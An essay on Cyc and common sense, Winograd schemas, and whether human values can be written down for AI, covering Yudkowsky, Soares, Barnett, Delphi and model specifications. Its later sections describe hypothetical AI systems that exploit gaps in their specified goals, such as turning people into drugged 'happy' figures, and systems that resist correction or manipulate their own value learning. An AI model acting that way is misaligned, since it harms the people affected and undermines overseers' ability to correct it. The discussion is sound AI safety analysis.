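The roboticist Hans Moravec stated his paradox in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain has large, highly refined systems for both. Abstract reasoning is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we find it hard because we are not yet very good at it.

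Moravec's evolutionary explanation does not carry over well to Cyc. Some of what Cyc's staff encoded, such as the fact that a solid object can't pass through a wall, may well rest on ancient abilities. But they also encoded knowledge too recent to have evolved, such as what doctors do, why businesses sell things, and that barns have roofs.

Introspection is a better link between Moravec's paradox and Cyc. People are best at what they do without noticing, and they find those things hard to describe. Cycorp's staff had this difficulty when they searched texts for facts that readers take for granted, though their problem was recall, and a good example usually solved it. Someone who reads about a horse with a wet head can say that horses have heads, but no example will help them say how they recognize a horse or keep their balance while leading one. Moravec's paradox is therefore good evidence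 that explicit encoding leaves out some abilities, but much weaker evidence about facts like those in Cyc.

Lenat thought these abilities mattered little for his purposes. In 1991 he and Feigenbaum dismissed the enthusiasm for giving AI systems bodies as a kind of mysticism. By 2023 he had softened this view a little, and he and Marcus listed being "sufficiently" embodied among the requirements for a trustworthy AI, though they added that many applications would need little or no embodiment. They also wrote that a robot may need an enormous number of accidents to learn to drive a car or clean a hotel room, while a person needs only modest practice, and they credited the difference to the person's background knowledge and reasoning.

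A 2026 experiment bears on that explanation. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave general-purpose language models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a real Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones. The models sent one command at a time, and a human supervisor sat ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts within one continuous chat, so it could use what had happened in earlier attempts. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way round on its first attempt and finished on its second, covering 135 meters in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, or about a third of walking pace. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9%, 10% and then 45% of the course in its three attempts.

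These models have a great deal of general knowledge about cars, yet three of the four that tried the course never finished it, according to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026). The site contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which took years of development and training specifically for driving. So background knowledge was not enough for most of the models, though their improvement from one attempt to the next gives Lenat and Marcus some support. The models also had to steer by typed commands, which is a severe handicap, and a person would probably drive badly that way too.

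Waymo's success is also a problem for a strong version of the paradox. Driving in traffic is the kind of skill Moravec thought difficult for machines, and machines acquired it through a lot of engineering and data. Robots have made progress indoors too. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it still made mistakes.

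A more general criticism is that the famous examples are a biased sample. Chess and walking are memorable because people and machines differ so much on them. People rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, like adding two small numbers, or hard for both, like forecasting a war. Without those, it is difficult to tell whether tasks are hard for machines because they are easy for people. Moravec's paradox describes AI in 1988 well, but it gives little reason to expect that machines will stay bad at a particular skill.

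### The councilmen and the demonstrators

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair of sentences that differ in one word. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." In the second, "advocated" replaces "feared".

"They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is identical, so the reader must be using something other than grammar. A council is responsible for public order, so fear of violence gives it a reason to refuse a permit. It also has a reason to refuse one to people who support violence, but a council that wanted violence would have no obvious reason to stop the demonstration.

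Lenat used nearly the same pair in 1995, with police arresting the demonstrators, to explain why Cyc had to be built before a program could read. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions", but that the task becomes trivial for a program that has a few facts about police and demonstrators. In another of his examples, word statistics are misleading. Someone who types that Huck rested his bare toes on the "warm rough wooden sock" obviously meant "dock", even though toes and socks often occur together. Although Lenat considered such sentences important, Cycorp never published a score for Cyc on a standard set of them.

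In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed using these pairs, which they called Winograd schemas, as an alternative to the Turing test. In a Turing test, a program can get through the conversation by changing the subject or making jokes, but with a schema it has to choose an answer. The questions had to be easy for people and, as far as possible, impossible to answer from word associations. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" makes a bad question, since pills can't be pregnant.

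The test looked very hard at first. A contest in 2016 offered $25,000 to a program that came close to human performance. The best entry answered 58% of the 60 first-round questions correctly, while guessing would have scored somewhat under half. The second round never took place. Three years later, a language model called RoBERTa, with extra training on similar questions, scored 90% on the standard set of 273 questions.

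That extra training came from WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 problems that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released in 2019 because they suspected that models were using shortcuts. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, a model can work out who "they" are by associating "predators" with "lions", without considering who ate whom. To remove such questions, the team used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data. They discarded questions that the classifiers consistently got right without having trained on them. On the remaining questions, the best model at the time scored 79% and people scored 94%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 87.5%.

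Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the challenge, later joined Vid Kocijan and others in writing *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023). They accepted that language models had beaten the test, but denied that this meant the models had human common sense.

### A learnable ability or a weak test?

This history could mean that machines can learn common sense without anyone listing it, or that the test never required much common sense. The second explanation was quite plausible in 2019. Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that models could often beat chance on a schema even when the researchers had deleted the part of the sentence needed to answer it. Scores also fell when a model had to get both sentences of a pair right to earn credit, as one would expect if it sometimes favored the same answer for both.

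Models' mistakes outside the test also suggested that their common sense was patchy. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT told them Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. SimpleBench, a 2024 set of trick questions about everyday situations, includes one about how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan after several minutes. When the benchmark was released, the best model scored about 42%, while a small group of people scored 84%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76%, and stronger models have come out since.

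Shortcuts in one set of questions can't explain improvement on tests designed to catch them, or models' ability to follow ordinary conversation about almost any subject. The first explanation now accounts for more of the evidence, although the second was right about the original test. A model may still reach a sensible answer in a very different way from a person, and may fail where a person wouldn't.

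Under either explanation, Lenat was wrong to think that a program needs hand-written knowledge to resolve such sentences. But neither explanation shows that people can't write common sense down. Someone who has seen the sentence about the councilmen can state the knowledge it needs in a minute or two. Cyc's task was harder because somebody had to enter the relevant facts before Cyc was given a sentence, and the next sentence might be about trophies and suitcases.

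## Does Cyc's record show that human values cannot be specified?

Anyone who writes down values for an AI system has a similar problem, because they can't know which situations the system will meet. Suppose a hospital tells a robot never to move a patient without consent. A nod may count as consent, unless the patient is half asleep. An unconscious patient can't consent at all, but the robot should still carry them out of a fire. To spell out these exceptions, somebody has to explain consent, harm and what a person is, and those concepts depend on the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff spent decades writing down. If nobody can finish listing that knowledge, the argument goes, any list of values will have gaps. A system that searches hard for the plan that scores best on the list may find one that exploits a gap.

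Cyc's record is evidence only about the gaps in an explicit specification. Cyc answered questions and had no goals of its own, so the claim that a system would exploit those gaps needs separate support.

### The burning building

The best-known version of the argument is a story in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify. It doesn't understand English, so you tell it to maximize her distance from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You would also have to specify that she not be badly burned or traumatized, and whether the family dog may die to save her. Yudkowsky compared adding these patches to entering sums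 one at a time in his addition parable, and concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he added that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. Not every omission would ruin the result, however. A reply to a related post, *On the fragility of values*, points out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. People might likewise keep a good thing the specification omits if it is a by-product of something the specification includes.

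Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explained why strong optimization makes omissions dangerous. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. His example was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognize happy faces and voices, then build a more intelligent system that produces as many of them as possible. Nobody would think to specify how big the happy people should be. But if the system has a fixed amount of material, then:

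```
number of happy-looking figures = material / size of each figure
```

The best score comes from making the figures tiny, so the system would manufacture huge numbers of cheap mechanical dolls. If the programmers require real people, it can drug them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centers of people's brains directly. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

Something like this happened on a small scale in a 2002 experiment that Soares cites, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The researchers had not ruled out this solution because they had not thought of it.

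In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called hand-coding values "explicit representation". He observed that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. Defining it as "enjoyment" only postpones the problem, because the definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operations and memory locations.

Yudkowsky and Soares did not base their case on Cyc. Yudkowsky criticized Cyc elsewhere, but his essay on wishes doesn't mention it. Soares compared specifying values to recognizing cats in a video, which is nearly impossible to program by hand but which a system can learn from examples. Cyc is therefore separate evidence for the claim that explicit lists have gaps, and its strength depends on how similar specifying common sense is to specifying human values.

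### Where values differ from common sense

Almost everyone agrees that half a table is not a table, but people disagree about whether a doctor may help a patient die, and more careful encoding would not settle that question. Cyc could have stored both positions in separate microtheories, but a system that has to act needs a way to choose between them, and people will disagree about that too. In this respect values are harder to specify than anything Cyc's staff attempted. However, the classic examples don't depend on moral disagreement, since everybody would agree that the Outcome Pump did the wrong thing.

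Mistakes about values may also do more harm. When Cyc inferred that a melted statue was still a statue, the remedy was to add a fact. A system pursuing a badly specified goal could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. It might also be harder to correct than Cyc, which had no motive to resist correction. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that a system learning new values already has some, which may make it unwilling to accept the new ones or lead it to manipulate the learning process.

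On the other hand, a system that already has the concepts may need only a short statement of values. A nurse doesn't need a definition of consent or a list of everything that can go wrong in a fire. In *Complexity of value* (2016), Yudkowsky limited his claim to an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". The programmers of such an AI would have to put everything it needed into its goals at the start. An AI that can consult people, or that has already learned what they mean by "harm", might need much less.

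The conclusion about values also depends on why Cyc fell short:

| If the reason was that... | ...then for values |
|---|---|
| common sense is a skill, not a set of statements | a list may describe good behavior but will not produce it |
| typing knowledge in was the wrong method | a system might still learn values from examples or text |
| the job was finite but unfinished | a complete list is possible, but an incomplete one may be dangerous |
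| outsiders can't tell what Cyc contained | Cyc is weak evidence in either direction |

The success of language models favors the second explanation but does not rule out the first. The third is less reassuring about values than about facts, because a powerful optimizer is free to do whatever an unfinished list of prohibitions omits, whereas an unfinished knowledge base may just be of little use.

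Cyc's staff also had less trouble writing knowledge down than getting a program to find it and connect it to ordinary language. If values are similar, people may be able to write a reasonable statement of them, but getting a system to apply it will be harder.

### A moral program built on Cyc

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program for making moral decisions from a group at Northwestern University. It contained about 1.2 million facts from the version of Cyc for researchers. The group wanted it to make the choices that people make in psychology experiments, whether or not those choices are the best ones.

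In one experiment, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect it. Psychologists explain this by calling life a "sacred value", which people refuse to trade off. They say that when such a value is at stake, people pay less attention to numbers and prefer not to act.

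MoralDM handles the case as follows. Somebody rewrites the dilemma in simplified English, and the program translates it into logic with some human help. Fixed rules then check whether it involves any sacred values of the culture being modeled. The program scores each option by its net effect on lives, which gives 900 for redirecting the convoy (1,000 saved minus 100 dead) and -900 for doing nothing. It compares the scores with a rule that has an adjustable parameter, k:

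```
A is close to B  if  |A - B| ≤ k × (the larger of |A| and |B|)
```

A higher k makes the program less sensitive to numbers, and the presence of a sacred value raises it. Here k goes from 0 to 1, the program treats the two scores as close, and it chooses to do nothing. (Taken literally, the published formula doesn't give this result, since the scores differ by 1,800 and the right-hand side is only 900. The program may have ignored the minus sign.)

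A second module looks for similar dilemmas that the program has already solved, such as one about moving road-safety money from an area where it saves 50 lives to one where it would save 200. If the two modules give different answers, the program follows its rules.

MoralDM reproduced the results of two psychological studies, but Dehghani and colleagues wrote that its moral rules were incomplete, so it would fail on some dilemmas. Cyc supplied concepts such as dying, giving an order and refugee camps. The researchers supplied the rules for making decisions, and the experimenters had already selected the morally relevant facts. The project shows that Cyc's concepts were good enough to express a moral rule, at least for simple cases, but not that a program could identify the morally relevant facts in a messier case.

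### Learning from a crowd

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had no hand-written moral rules. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), its developers took a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million crowdworker judgments about everyday situations, drawn from existing datasets. The finished system labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

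*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. GPT-4 agreed on 79.5%, without any examples to guide it. Delphi still reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, which is at most about 1,700 judgments. That result supports the idea that values are relatively easy to add once a system has the concepts. However, the new examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, which made the test easier.

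The public quickly found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it rated spending $15 million on your children's Christmas presents as acceptable, but $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors easily got it to give racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal answers, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. Its developers gave the example of running a red light, which should never be acceptable just because someone is in a hurry.

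Delphi also faced the problem of moral disagreement. Most of its crowdworkers were educated white Americans. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that even a representative sample would only describe what people think, while a machine that gives out moral verdicts inevitably creates and reinforces norms. In partial reply, Jiang and colleagues proposed a hybrid approach, citing the philosopher John Rawls, who came to think that moral theory should use general principles to correct people's judgments about cases, as well as the reverse. On this view, explicit statements are still useful for correcting what a system has learned from examples.

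### Knowing values and acting on them

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had weakened the older worry about specification. He claimed that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does, not that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because you can describe an outcome to it and read its answer. Barnett thought the complexity of human values shows mainly that an AI has to learn them, and shows little about how hard it is to make AI safe.

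Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because people have to get all that content into an AI's goals, which is much harder than getting it into its knowledge. Soares had made the same distinction in 2015 with an example from evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway.

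Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, asked what GPT-4 had added, since an AI could always have asked a human which outcomes are good. He said MIRI had never considered the kind of function Barnett described an important part of the problem. Barnett replied with a passage, probably by Yudkowsky, about a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value to us. According to the passage, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" of identifying values for a superintelligence. This partly supports Barnett's reading of the history, although "true value" is a higher standard than an ordinary person's judgment.

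Other participants questioned the distinction between predicting human preferences and sharing them. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts them. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thought the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but not as a robot, because acting in the world offers more ways to exploit small differences between its values and ours.

Barnett seems right that writing the specification has become much easier. Nobody has to define "harm" in code before a system can use the concept. The reply is right that being able to use the concept doesn't determine what the system will do, and the same would have been true of a finished Cyc.

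Learned values can also have gaps. Soares imagined training a system on highly rated examples of happy people and poorly rated examples of pointless suffering. The trainers might never think to include a mechanical doll that imitates happiness, and the system might rate such dolls highly. This is the same gap as in Hibbard's proposal, but harder to find because there is no list to inspect.

### Writing for a reader with common sense

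AI companies now write their values in ordinary language and rely on the model's common sense to interpret them. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Most of it explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and it leaves many decisions to Claude's judgment. It has a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make biological weapons. It uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their normal senses, without defining them.

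OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, is more like a rulebook. It ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users', and it includes sample requests with good and bad responses. It also tells the model to consider both the literal wording of an instruction and the intention behind it.

In Lenat's terms, the companies write the black print, and the model fills in the white space from what it has learned. The companies use these documents to create and grade training examples, and the training changes the model's weights. The model does not execute the documents like a program. This process can go wrong if a document doesn't settle a case or if the model doesn't learn to follow the document.

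*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases that models' written specifications leave unsettled. The team generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Models from different companies may differ because their makers want different things, so the results for five OpenAI models, which share one specification, are more informative. All five broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often when the models disagreed strongly. Three language models acting as judges agreed only moderately about which responses complied with it. The team designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often problems arise in normal use, but they show that a careful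 document in plain English still has gaps and contradictions.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether models learn to act on such documents. In experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models, training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to nearly zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. This is a little like Yudkowsky's calculator, which gets the sums on its list right and fails on the others. Training that dealt with reasons carried over better to new situations.

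Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov's team, which found some methods that worked on some older models, because Lindsey was describing the general pattern. If he is right, a model may understand a sentence like "don't deceive people" and still follow it only in situations similar to its training.
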